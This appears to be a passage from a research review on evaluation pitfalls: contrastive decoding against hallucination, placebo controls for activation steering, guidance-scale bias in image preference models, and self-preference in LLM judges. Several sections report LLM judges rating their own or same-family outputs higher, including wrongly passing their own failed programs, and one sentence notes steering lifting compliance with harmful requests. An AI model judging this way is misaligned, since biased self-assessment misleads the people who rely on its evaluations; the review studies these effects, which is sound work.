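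Greedy decoding does better than any of these methods. On the easiest GQA subset, LLaVA-v1.5-7B scored 83.8 per cent with sampling, 86.6 with VCD and sampling, and 89.4 with greedy decoding alone. Whether VCD appears to help therefore depends on the baseline, since it scored 2.8 points above sampling but 2.8 below greedy decoding.

### Does the correction follow the error?

A correction that suppresses hallucinations has to be different when the model is hallucinating than when it is answering correctly. *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs* (Bendre, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 9,000 POPE questions with LLaVA-v1.5-7B. For the questions that the model answered "Yes", about 260 wrongly and 3,453 correctly, it measured how far each method moved the log-odds of "Yes".

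The main statistic, the AUC, is the chance that a method pushes down a randomly chosen wrong "Yes" more than a randomly chosen right one. A value of 0.5 means the size of the push is unrelated to whether the "Yes" is wrong.

| Method | AUC | Average shift, wrong "Yes" | Average shift, right "Yes" | Wrong "Yes" answers pushed further towards "Yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCD | 0.523 | +3.32 | +3.60 | 96.5% |
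| ICD | 0.639 | −0.17 | −0.06 | 25.7% |
| SID | 0.691 | +1.61 | +3.11 | 79.7% |

VCD's AUC is indistinguishable from chance. ICD and SID have higher AUCs, but this corrects few answers. ICD's pushes are tiny compared with the model's typical log-odds of about 3.2. SID pushes both right and wrong answers towards "Yes", though it pushes the wrong ones less.

The test might not be sensitive enough to detect a useful correction, so Bendre and colleagues made an artificial one from a classifier that estimates from the model's activations whether the object is present. It reached an AUC of 0.885. The model therefore contains the information, and a classifier can read it as early as the eighth of 32 layers. But the handicapped runs also contain much of it, and the subtraction cancels whatever the two runs have in common.

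This analysis covers only questions that the model answered with "Yes", but VCD's gains on POPE come from changing "No" to "Yes". It therefore doesn't test whether VCD helps the model find objects it had missed, which a method could do well even if it didn't reduce invented objects at all.

On a yes-or-no question, the correction is a single number added to the log-odds. In another control, Bendre and colleagues replaced VCD's 9,000 different corrections with their average, 1.23, which contains no information about any particular image. Accuracy rose from 85.04 to 86.48 per cent, against 85.49 for greedy decoding. The same replacement raised SID's accuracy from 85.89 to 86.43 and lowered ICD's from 85.04 to 84.93. Any information the corrections contain about the image must be in how they vary from question to question, and for VCD and SID that variation lowered accuracy.

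### Greedy decoding as the hidden cause

A bias towards "Yes" can't help when a model describes an image freely. CHAIR scores these descriptions by checking the objects they mention against a list of the objects in the image. CHAIR-S is the percentage of descriptions with at least one invented object, and CHAIR-I is the percentage of mentioned objects that are invented. Bendre and colleagues used 500 COCO images and three models. Each cell gives CHAIR-S and then CHAIR-I, and lower is better.

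| Decoding | LLaVA-v1.5-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InternVL3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 57.4 / 17.3 | 31.2 / 10.4 | 33.5 / 9.1 |
| Sampling with VCD | 57.2 / 17.4 | 28.8 / 8.9 | 33.5 / 9.5 |
| Sampling with SID | 51.8 / 15.0 | 29.6 / 9.9 | 33.2 / 9.3 |
| Sampling with the constraint only | 53.4 / 16.3 | 23.5 / 7.5 | 29.7 / 8.4 |
| Greedy decoding | 50.0 / 13.9 | 22.8 / 7.3 | 29.4 / 8.1 |

Greedy decoding has the best score in every column. VCD and SID already include the constraint, so the effect of the contrast itself should be measured against the constraint-only row. Adding the contrast worsens CHAIR-S in five of six cases. The exception is SID on LLaVA, whose lead of 1.6 points could easily be chance with 500 images. Yin and colleagues found that the contrast also worsened scores under greedy decoding. In their setup, where all the scores were much lower, VCD raised CHAIR-S from 21.6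 to 25.4 and SID raised it to 24.9.

LLaVA-Bench, a set of 60 open questions about images with an LLM judge, gives a similar ranking, with higher scores better.

| Decoding | LLaVA-v1.5-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InternVL3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 56.1 | 73.9 | 76.3 |
| Sampling with the constraint only | 56.7 | 80.6 | 77.1 |
| Greedy decoding | 62.1 | 83.6 | 79.3 |

Yin and colleagues, but not Bendre and colleagues, ran the contrastive methods on this benchmark. Under greedy decoding, VCD scored 64.6 and SID scored 64.9, compared with 65.7 without contrast.

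Both papers describe the constraint as making sampling close to greedy decoding, which is often true for yes-or-no questions but exaggerated for longer text at the usual setting. Bendre and colleagues measured how much the vocabulary of LLaVA's samples overlapped with that of its greedy answers, on a scale where 1 means identical vocabularies. The overlap was 0.41 with the constraint and 0.34 without it. Yet the constraint closes more than 90 per cent of the CHAIR-S gap between sampling and greedy decoding on Qwen and InternVL, and about half of it on LLaVA. So most of the benefit probably comes from discarding improbable tokens, as the reduced-variety explanation predicts, and the text can otherwise remain quite unlike greedy text.

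### Noise in place of the correction

In their most literal placebo test, Bendre and colleagues kept the constraint but replaced the correction with Gaussian noise of the same average and spread. On LLaVA, the noise version scored 51.4 on CHAIR-S (lower is better), compared with 57.2 for VCD, and 51.5, compared with 51.8 for SID.

They tested the noise on only one model. The noise also beat the constraint alone, which scored 53.4, even though noise can't contain any information about the image. Differences of about two points in this experiment therefore probably mean little, but VCD's deficit of nearly six is harder to dismiss. The paper also leaves unclear whether every candidate token got its own random number. If the same number was added to all the logits, the probabilities wouldn't change and the noise condition would be identical to the constraint alone, but VCD would still have done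 worse than the noise condition.

Bendre and colleagues conclude that the correction has no hallucination-specific signal, which seems too strong for SID. They also looked at the object names among the ten highest-scoring candidates at each step. In all three models, SID raised the logits of real objects more than those of invented ones. On LLaVA, the average change was +0.51 for real objects and −0.19 for invented ones. Since the softmax depends on differences between logits, this favours real objects. SID's correction apparently contains some information about the image, but not enough to beat greedy decoding.

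### How far this applies to text

Text-only contrastive decoding usually uses a different, smaller network as the weak model. The strongest evidence for the method is O'Brien and Lewis's result on school mathematics, which the hidden causes found in the image studies don't explain well. The gain was over greedy decoding, and the constraint alone cannot change greedy output because it always keeps the top token. The answers are also numbers, so there is no equivalent of pushing every answer towards "Yes".

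There is also reason to expect that subtracting a much smaller model's logits works better than subtracting those of a handicapped copy. The copy has the same weights as the original, so most of what the model knows appears in both runs and cancels. A much smaller model lacks some of the large model's skills, so more of those skills should remain after the subtraction. This argument rests only on the design. A direct test would subtract the weak model's logits for some other problem, or noise of matching size for each token, and see whether accuracy still rises.

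The criticism applies more strongly to the original human evaluation by Li and colleagues, which compared contrastive decoding with nucleus sampling. The two methods discard improbable tokens by different rules, so some of the readers' preference may be due to the constraint. The criticism may also apply to DoLa, which takes its weak model from the same network.

### Relabelled answers

Researchers often build steering vectors from multiple-choice questions, and a vector meant to encode an answer's meaning may encode its letter instead. In *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) separated the two by keeping the vector fixed and changing the letters.

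Their main dataset, NormBank, asks whether a behaviour is taboo, normal or expected in a given context. Cooking on a boat, for example, is expected of the chef and taboo for the engineer. To build a vector towards "expected", they averaged the activations just before the answer in cases where "expected" was correct, then subtracted the same average for cases where "taboo" was correct. The options at this stage were A for taboo, B for normal and C for expected.

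At test time, A might stand for "expected", B for "taboo" and C for "normal". The vector should then raise A relative to B if it encodes the options' meanings, but should still raise C relative to A if it encodes their letters.

Gao and colleagues measured both effects as changes in the difference between two log-probabilities, averaged over four models, and subtracted the effect of random vectors of the same length. With the original letters, the two effects are the same by definition, and both were 4.63. Under the five other assignments, the letter effect ranged from 3.00 to 4.13. The meaning effect ranged from −0.97 to 2.18 and was negative or close to zero in three of the five cases.

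The letter C was also always in the third row, so the vector might have encoded the position. To test this, Gao and colleagues shuffled the rows. They also replaced the letters with X, Y and Z or with 1, 2 and 3, treating X and 1 as equivalent to A. The letter, or its equivalent, mattered more than the row in all four models, though the new symbols weakened the effect considerably. In this larger test, Qwen2.5-7B followed the meaning more than the letter, while the other three models followed the letter more.

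In a further control, Gao and colleagues read the activations at the end of the scenario, before the question and options appeared. The resulting vector's letter effect was 98 per cent smaller than the original's. They also split the original vector into two parts. The part to which the letters' logits are most sensitive made up 15 per cent of the vector's squared length but produced 96 per cent of the letter effect. Removing that part did not reveal a stronger effect of meaning. On these questions, then, the vector mainly pushed the model towards writing a particular letter.

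Steering did not help the models distinguish between contexts either. Gao and colleagues took pairs of contexts for the same behaviour and checked whether the model favoured the higher label more strongly in the context where that label was correct. Steering lowered the share of correctly ranked pairs by 0.2 to 1.5 points compared with random vectors, depending on the answer format. Like VCD on POPE, it shifted answers in one direction without making the models better at identifying when that direction was correct.

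The result varies by task and model. On MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, the average over models again favoured the letter, but Qwen followed the meaning. On a dataset of bad, acceptable and good actions, the average favoured the meaning. A version of Inference-Time Intervention followed the letters on NormBank in all three models where it worked. This doesn't directly undermine the truthfulness results of Li and colleagues, because they derived their directions from full written answers with no letters.

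Scoring by multiple-choice letters can also make a vector look better or worse than it is in ordinary use. Gao and colleagues tested published vectors for Llama-2 on both multiple-choice questions and free text. The refusal vector greatly raised the multiple-choice score but did not make free-text answers more like refusals. The sycophancy vector lowered the multiple-choice score but made free-text answers more sycophantic, by 1.11 points on a scale of 0 to 10.

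### Random directions

The usual control for a steering vector is a random direction, which rarely raises scores much. *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (Hsu, Beaglehole and colleagues, 2026) reports an exception.

The experiment steered four models towards 11 behaviours, such as reasoning step by step or writing programs in C++, without mentioning the behaviour in the prompt. Some steering directions came from classifiers trained to detect the behaviour, and others were random. The steering strength was either fixed or recomputed at every token and layer. The table gives the gain over the unsteered model in percentage points, averaged over the four models.

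| Behaviour | Classifier direction, fixed strength | Random direction, fixed strength | Classifier direction, learned strength | Random direction, learned strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step mathematics | 18.0 | −2.0 | 52.0 | 50.0 |
| C++ programs | 56.8 | 1.3 | 62.3 | 62.3 |
| Avoiding repetition | 53.5 | 31.5 | 88.8 | 90.3 |
| Positive sentiment | 75.0 | 4.3 | 76.5 | 36.5 |
| Pompous vocabulary | 75.0 | 0.3 | 70.3 | 7.0 |
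| Average of all 11 | 42.8 | 5.4 | 55.8 | 38.5 |

At a fixed strength, random directions have little effect, so the effect depends on which direction is used. When the strength is learned, however, random directions perform nearly as well as the classifier directions on six of the 11 behaviours. Changing a single entry of the activation vector at each layer works about as well.

A random direction can still work because the method learns how far to push along it. At each layer, the method multiplies the current activations by a learned list of numbers, adds up the products and a constant, and pushes that far along the fixed direction. Hsu and colleagues trained these lists on ten examples of the desired output. For Llama-3.1-8B, the lists contain about 131,000 numbers, as many as the steering vectors Sinii and colleagues trained for a model of that size. An intervention with that many trained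 numbers is not a placebo, even if its direction is random. The strengths now carry the information about the task, and later layers can apparently respond to a varying signal along almost any direction. The results for pompous vocabulary suggest that style is harder to produce this way.

These gains are also measured against a model given no instruction about the behaviour. With a plain instruction in the prompt, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 86.8 per cent on ten of the eleven behaviours, compared with 86.3 for steering with the classifier direction and learned strength. On the eleventh, complying with harmful requests, the instruction scored 13 and steering scored 88.

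A random direction can also be too weak a placebo. Gao and colleagues drew some random vectors from the part of the activation space that affects the letters and others from the rest. Those from the letter part disturbed the answer probabilities nearly as much as the real vector's letter component did, but produced less than a twentieth of its letter effect. The others barely changed the probabilities, even though they were more than twice as long. So if a random vector of the same length as the real one leaves the score unchanged, the reason may be that it left the output unchanged. A stricter placebo disturbs the output as much as the real vector does.

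### Unequal tuning

A gain can also come from the search for a good setting. Vu and Nguyen (2025) point out in *Angular Steering* that activation vectors grow longer from layer to layer, so the effect of a given strength depends on where it is applied. Researchers therefore try many layers and strengths. *Where Steering Signals Come From*, for example, reports the best score over a grid of source layers, intervention layers and strengths. This is reasonable for comparing sources of steering vectors, since they all get the same search, but it would be unfair as a comparison with an unsteered model that had only one try.

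Suppose an intervention has no effect, and a researcher tries it at 20 strengths on 100 questions that the model answers correctly half the time. Each measured accuracy has a standard error of 5 points. If the errors were independent, the best of the 20 would average about 59 per cent, an apparent gain of 9 points from luck alone. In practice, the errors are partly shared because all the strengths are tested on the same questions, so the bias is smaller. The bias also shrinks as the number of questions grows. Bendre and colleagues picked their best constant for POPE on the same questions they used to score it, but they chose only one number and used 9,000 questions, so luck can't have added much to the score.

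The remedy is to choose the setting on questions separate from the test questions, as Wu and colleagues did for AxBench. Hsu and colleagues chose their fixed strengths on ten prompts per behaviour and tested them on 50 others. Gao and colleagues fixed the layer and strength of their NormBank vectors before testing any new lettering, and tuned Inference-Time Intervention on separate validation data.

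Selecting the steering strength on held-out questions removes the luck, but researchers often still leave the baseline untuned. They could also tune the unsteered model's prompt, temperature and rule for discarding tokens. If they try 20 strengths for the vector, a fair comparison also tries 20 combinations of prompt and temperature on the unsteered model and selects the best one on the same held-out questions. For image models, a similar precaution is to compare methods at matched guidance scales.

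## Tests of the raters themselves

Matching guidance scales matters because some image-scoring models rate images higher when guidance is stronger, even when the images look worse. Researchers can detect this bias by changing one feature of the outputs and checking whether the score changes, or by comparing an automatic rater's choices with people's.

### Stronger guidance and higher image scores

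*Guidance Matters* (2026) examines the preference models used to measure progress in image generation. For the prompt "An astronaut riding a horse", the preference model HPS v2 scored Stable Diffusion XL's image 31.45 at a guidance scale of 5.5, 32.23 at 10, 32.57 at 15 and 32.60 at 20. That rise of about 1.1 is larger than the 0.8 that the best newer guidance method in the study gained on average over 100 prompts. Yet the researchers describe images at the high scales as oversaturated and full of artefacts. This is their own judgement, because they had no independent people rate the images.

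Colour saturation is part of the explanation. The researchers took 20 real photographs and changed only the saturation. HPS v2 scores rose significantly with saturation for 14 of the 20, and so did scores from ImageReward, another preference model, for the same number. No guidance was involved, so a closer match to a prompt can't explain the rise. Strong guidance also makes images match their prompts better, and the score combines this real improvement with the effect of saturation.

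### A guidance scale for any method

Newer guidance methods often beat plain classifier-free guidance on these scores. *Guidance Matters* calculates each method's equivalent guidance scale to find out how much of the gain comes from stronger guidance alone.

At every step, an image model predicts the noise in the current image twice, without the prompt (e₀) and with it (e₁). Plain guidance then uses

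e₀ + ω(e₁ − e₀),

where ω is the guidance scale. A newer method arrives at some other prediction, e\*. Projecting its change, e\* − e₀, onto the direction of plain guidance, e₁ − e₀, splits the prediction into

e\* = e₀ + ωₑ(e₁ − e₀) + r,

where r is the part at right angles to that direction. The effective guidance scale is

ωₑ = (e\* − e₀)·(e₁ − e₀) / |e₁ − e₀|².

Suppose e₁ − e₀ is (1, 0) and the method's change is (8, 2). The effective scale is then 8, and the remainder r is (0, 2). If the researcher had set the guidance scale to 5.5, the method has raised it to 8 and also added r.

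Some methods alter the image between steps rather than the noise prediction. For these, the researchers calculate which prediction would have produced the altered image. They then average the effective scale over all steps, run plain guidance at that average, and count how often the newer method still wins. The match is rough because a method's effective scale may vary from step to step, while plain guidance uses the same scale throughout.

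### Eight methods at matched strength

The table shows results for Stable Diffusion XL on 3,200 prompts. The last two columns give the percentage of prompts on which HPS v2 scored the method's image higher than the image from plain guidance, first at the usual scale of 5.5 and then at the method's effective scale.

| Method | What it does | Effective scale | Wins against 5.5 | Wins at matched scale |
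|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z-Sampling | Alternates denoising under strong guidance with adding noise back under weak guidance | 12.4 | 91 | 72 |
| CFG++ | Reformulates the guidance step to keep images realistic | 9.1 | 83 | 66 |
| SAG | Contrasts the model with a version whose attention is blurred | 7.4 | 80 | 64 |
| SEG | Similar, with another kind of blurring | 6.1 | 70 | 66 |
| PAG | Similar, with disturbed attention | 6.0 | 68 | 65 |
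| TDG | Contrasts the prompt with a damaged copy | 8.3 | 67 | 47 |
| FreeU | Amplifies certain internal features | 7.4 | 63 | 50 |
| APG | Removes the part of guidance that oversaturates images | 13.3 | 18 | 19 |

Z-Sampling, CFG++ and SAG lose about half of their lead over an even split, and TDG and FreeU lose all of it. SEG and PAG hardly change because their effective scales are close to 5.5. Five of the eight methods still win comfortably on HPS v2, so the abstract's claim that all the methods suffer severely is too strong. Averaged over five scores, however, only Z-Sampling stays clearly ahead, with 62 per cent, while the others range from 41 to 53 per cent.

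Even Z-Sampling's lead may be partly an artefact. On a smaller set of 100 prompts, plain guidance averaged 29.05 on HPS v2 at a scale of 8.9 and 29.30 at 15.1, but only 28.80 at 13.5, the scale matched to Z-Sampling. Something besides the guidance scale must have differed between those runs, and it seems to have lowered the baseline score that Z-Sampling was compared with. Matching the scale also removes only one of the rater's possible biases. If the remainder r makes colours brighter in some other way, Z-Sampling will still score higher without making better images.

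APG may have the opposite problem. It is designed to prevent oversaturation, so a rater that gives saturated images higher scores will tend to underrate it. *Guidance Matters* concludes that these scores can't reflect APG's real performance. That is plausible, but the published figures for APG are hard to reconcile with each other. Its average HPS v2 score on the 100 prompts was higher than that of plain guidance at 5.5 (28.70 against 28.51), yet it won on only 20 per cent of them. For both figures to be right, APG's margin when it won would have to be much larger, on average, than when it lost.

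The gains were smaller on the newer Stable Diffusion 3.5. Three of the methods were tested on the 100 prompts, and they won 40, 53 and 61 per cent of the HPS v2 comparisons against plain guidance at its usual scale.

### A method built to win on scores

The researchers designed one of the eight methods, TDG (transcendent diffusion guidance), to show how easily a useless method can look good. TDG replaces a random half of the prompt's tokens with blanks and gets a third noise prediction from this damaged prompt. It then pushes the image away from both that prediction and the one made without a prompt. The researchers chose TDG's settings by searching for the highest win rate on HPS v2.

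The paper's appendix also gives a theory. Plain guidance can only move along the line through two predictions, while a third prediction opens up a plane, and a larger search space should lead to better images. This sounds as plausible as the theories behind many published methods, but a simpler explanation is that TDG may simply be applying stronger guidance. The two pushes in its formula have a combined weight of 1.8 times the ordinary guidance scale, or 9.9 instead of 5.5. Because they point in somewhat different directions, the effective scale is 8.3. Against plain guidance at that scale, TDG won 47 per cent of the HPS v2 comparisons, down from 67.

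This is good evidence that a method can score higher on HPS v2 just by strengthening guidance. It is weaker evidence that TDG's images are no better than ordinary guidance produces at 5.5, because nobody asked people to compare them. GenEval checks whether an image contains the requested objects in the right number, colour and position. TDG scored 58.3 per cent on it, against 55.8 for ordinary guidance at 5.5 and 57.2 at the matched scale.

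### Which scores resist the bias

The more a score favours strong guidance, the further the methods' win rates fall when plain guidance gets the same strength. On the 3,200 prompts, the eight methods' win rates fell by an average of 11.5 points on HPS v2, 7 on ImageReward, and nearly 5 on both CLIPScore, which measures how well an image matches its prompt, and PickScore, another preference model. By these figures, PickScore is moderately biased, though *Guidance Matters* describes it as an exception to the bias in one place and as strongly affected in another.

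Average win rates rose only on the aesthetics predictor AES, by 3 points, so strongly guided images tended to score lower on it. AES can't replace the other scores because it doesn't use the prompt. A lovely picture of a cat would score highly even if the user had asked for a giraffe. HPS v3, a later version of HPS v2, still has the bias toward strong guidance. On the 100 prompts, all eight methods did worse on it at matched scales, by 1 to 12 points.

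GenEval scores also rose with stronger plain guidance, from 55.8 per cent at a scale of 5.5 to between 56.1 and 59.6 per cent at the matched scales. This looks more like a real gain in following the prompt than another instance of the same bias, since bright colours don't change how many dogs are in a picture. *Guidance Matters* counts it as bias.

Preference models can also reward features that have nothing to do with quality. In *Bias at the End of the Score*, Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026) kept image models' weights frozen and adjusted only the random noise from which each image starts, to raise a preference model's score. The prompts, such as "a photo of a doctor working at the hospital", mentioned neither race nor gender. When they optimised for ImageReward or HPS, more than 80 per cent of the images that had shown Black people were labelled by a classifier as showing White people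 afterwards. When they optimised for PickScore, using prompts that did specify the person, the share of images that a classifier flagged as sexual rose by an average of 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men. The scores rose throughout, but the reason was not visible from the scores alone.

### LLM judges and predictable text

LLM judges may have a similar bias towards text they can easily predict. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri, 2025) compared eight judges with human votes from Chatbot Arena, where users choose between two chatbots' answers. GPT-4 agreed with people 94.5 per cent of the time when they preferred its own answer, but only 42.5 per cent of the time when they preferred the other one.

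To look for a cause, they sorted pairs of answers by the difference in the perplexity the judge assigned to them. Most judges chose the lower-perplexity, or more predictable, answer more often than people did, and the pattern was much the same when neither answer was the judge's own. They concluded that judges prefer their own text because it is familiar. But they could not obtain perplexities for GPT-4, the judge with the largest bias, so they did not test this explanation on it.

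Noise in the human votes could cause part of the difference. If predictable answers tend to be better, careless raters will choose them less often than careful raters do, at a rate closer to half. The human curve would then be flatter than the judge's even if both had the same preferences.

Later work suggests that predictability has a moderate effect on judges' preferences. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness or Fluency?*, had judges choose between quiz answers written in different languages. Judges' preferences correlated with the difference in log perplexity at about −0.3 to −0.4, so perplexity accounted for roughly 9 to 16 per cent of the variation. Judges also tended to prefer English answers to equally predictable ones in other languages.

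### Familiarity and self-preference

A judge may favour answers from its own model family because those answers are better. In *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026), a Qwen judge seemed strongly biased towards Qwen's answers and a Yi judge seemed unbiased, mainly because Qwen's answers were the strongest of the four families' and Yi's the weakest. The researchers therefore compared different judges on the same answers. Each family's answers did better with a judge from that family than with the other three judges, by 6.7 percentage points on average.

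Judges found text from their own family about twice as probable per token as text from other families. Adding this difference in predictability to a regression of the judges' choices reduced the same-family coefficient from 0.299 to 0.116, a 61 per cent reduction. Awuni and colleagues call the reduction descriptive, not causal. Text that a judge finds predictable may also meet its standards in other ways, and the regression would count all of that as an effect of predictability. The judges were also rather poor, changing their choice in 55 per cent of pairs when the two answers swapped places.

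Two other studies find that familiarity does not explain self-preference, though neither rules out a preference for predictable text. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) asked judges whether programs passed particular tests, which a computer can check. They divided how often a judge wrongly passed its own failed work by how often it wrongly passed failed work from unrelated models. If familiarity were the whole cause, this ratio should fall to 1 among outputs with similar perplexity. It was still 1.48 among the quarter of outputs most predictable to the judges.

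On medical conversations, the same ratio was only 1.03. The nine judges in this analysis showed little self-preference to explain there, as their ratios were already scattered around 1. The judges' ability to recognise their own work made more difference. On the programs, the ratio was 1.88 for outputs that a judge correctly identified as its own and 0.72 for those it did not.

In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) removed writing style as a factor by having ten models each pick 20 story elements from a list of 200 ready-made sentences. The models then rated one another's selections without knowing who had made them. After adjusting for selection quality and judge strictness, and excluding two judges that gave almost everything the same marks, Chae and colleagues found an average self-preference of 0.003 on a seven-point scale.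 Telling a judge that a selection was its own, truthfully or not, raised the rating by 0.43 points compared with telling it that the selection was another model's.

Chae and colleagues argue that familiarity can't be a substantial cause of self-preference in their experiment, because each model's selections follow a recognisable pattern and should have been familiar to it. But they did not measure perplexity, and every selection used the same stock sentences. If judges favour familiar wording, self-preference should disappear when all the wording is the same, so the result fits Wataoka and colleagues' explanation at least as well.

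Researchers also disagree about how common self-preference is. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) reports that every judge in a medical test ranked its own answers higher than outside judges did. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) tested three model families and, after subtracting human ratings of the same answers, found no significant preference in any of them for answers from the judge's own family.

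Judges that favour their own work may do so for reasons other than familiarity. For example, a model that misses a flaw while writing is likely to miss it again while judging.

### Length and its correction

Long answers have a similar advantage with many judges. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found a length bias in three of four judge models, but none in the fourth, Skywork. If steering happens to make a model's answers longer, its score could therefore rise with one judge but not with another.

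The AlpacaEval benchmark now reports length-controlled win rates to reduce the effect of answer length on scores. It fits a regression to the judge's choices, with the difference in length as one input, then calculates what the win rate would have been if that difference were zero. If a steered model wins 58 per cent of comparisons and the regression attributes 6 points of that to its longer answers, its corrected win rate is 52 per cent. The correction also removes credit for extra length that was useful, such as a missing step in a proof.

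Researchers could correct for predictability in the same way by adding the judge's perplexity to the regression, much as Awuni and colleagues did. The correction matters most when methods have similar scores. In the AlpacaEval top ten that Awuni and colleagues used for comparison, neighbouring models were typically 1.1 points apart after the length correction, far less than the 6.7 points that models gained from a judge of the same family in their experiment.

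Using several judges helps with some biases. On the programming tests, Pombal and colleagues found that GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to wrongly pass its own failed work as it was to wrongly pass that of unrelated models. A majority vote of five judges reduced the ratio to 4. A vote can cancel each judge's preference for related models, but not a preference that all the judges share. The five judges tended to make the same mistakes, even on tests that every model's program had failed.

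### Does steered text benefit from the judges' taste?

If steering makes text more predictable, and judges favour predictable text, then steered outputs should receive higher scores than they deserve. This is still a conjecture, and only some steering methods make text more predictable.

The explanation that judges favor predictable text is most convincing for sharpening, which promotes text that the model already finds probable. A judge from the same family, or one trained on similar data, will find much of the same text probable. Any bonus the judge gives for predictability should therefore grow with sharpening, whether or not quality improves. Guidance also lowers entropy, so the same may apply to it at moderate scales.

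Steering towards an unusual concept probably has the opposite effect. A soup recipe that keeps mentioning dog training is hard to predict, so a judge that prefers predictable text would score it lower. The effect of contrastive decoding is less clear because it favours tokens to which a weak model assigns low probability. Its text might therefore be unpredictable to a small judge but not to a large one. The conjecture thus predicts inflated scores for some interventions and depressed scores for others. The agreement between people and the LLM judge in the study by Xenos and colleagues shows no sign of a large bias in either direction for concept steering.

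*When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) comes close to testing the sharpening case. It compares the scores that two LLM judges and human raters gave to GPT-2 text written at three temperatures. Both judges were furthest from the human scores on the low-temperature text, which is the most predictable. The average error was 32.0 points at low temperature and 24.3 at high temperature for one judge, LLaMA-3-8B, and 22.1 and 14.7 for the other. However, the published errors are absolute, so they don't show whether the judges scored the low-temperature text higher or lower than the human raters did. GPT-2 also tends to repeat itself at low temperatures, so the larger errors may only reflect a disagreement between the judges and the human raters about how much repetition matters.

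A direct test would collect steered and unsteered answers to the same prompts, have people and LLM judges compare them blind, and record each answer's perplexity under each judge. If the conjecture is right, a judge should favour the steered answer more than people do when steering made the text more predictable to that judge, and less than people do when it made the text less predictable. Adding lower-temperature unsteered answers that are as predictable as the steered ones would show whether the judges respond to predictability in general or to something else about steering.

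### When people share the taste

A rater that favours some trait is not always wrong, because people may favour it too. *Guidance Matters* itself attributes the bias of preference models to a human fondness for bright colours, so HPS v2 may be correct in predicting that people would choose the astronaut at a guidance scale of 20. If it is, the researchers are objecting to popular taste rather than to an error by the rater. Only a human comparison could show whether the prediction is correct.

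Length is a similar case. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, human scores rose slightly with response length (a correlation of 0.16), while neither judge's scores correlated significantly with it. A judge that slightly favoured longer answers would have shared the human raters' preference on those texts. People may also favour predictable writing, since it can be easier to read. Wataoka and colleagues' evidence for a bias is that judges favoured it more than people did.

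So the relevant comparison is between the size of the judge's preference and the size of the human one. Even a preference that people fully share may be a poor guide, depending on what the outputs are for. *Guidance Matters* raised Stable Diffusion XL's guidance scale from 5.5 to 10 and tested the results on a benchmark called OneIG-Bench. The score for how well images matched their prompts rose from 0.564 to 0.594, but the diversity score fell from 0.440 to 0.404. The stronger setting may well suit someone who wants a single picture, but a designer who asks for twenty will get less variety.
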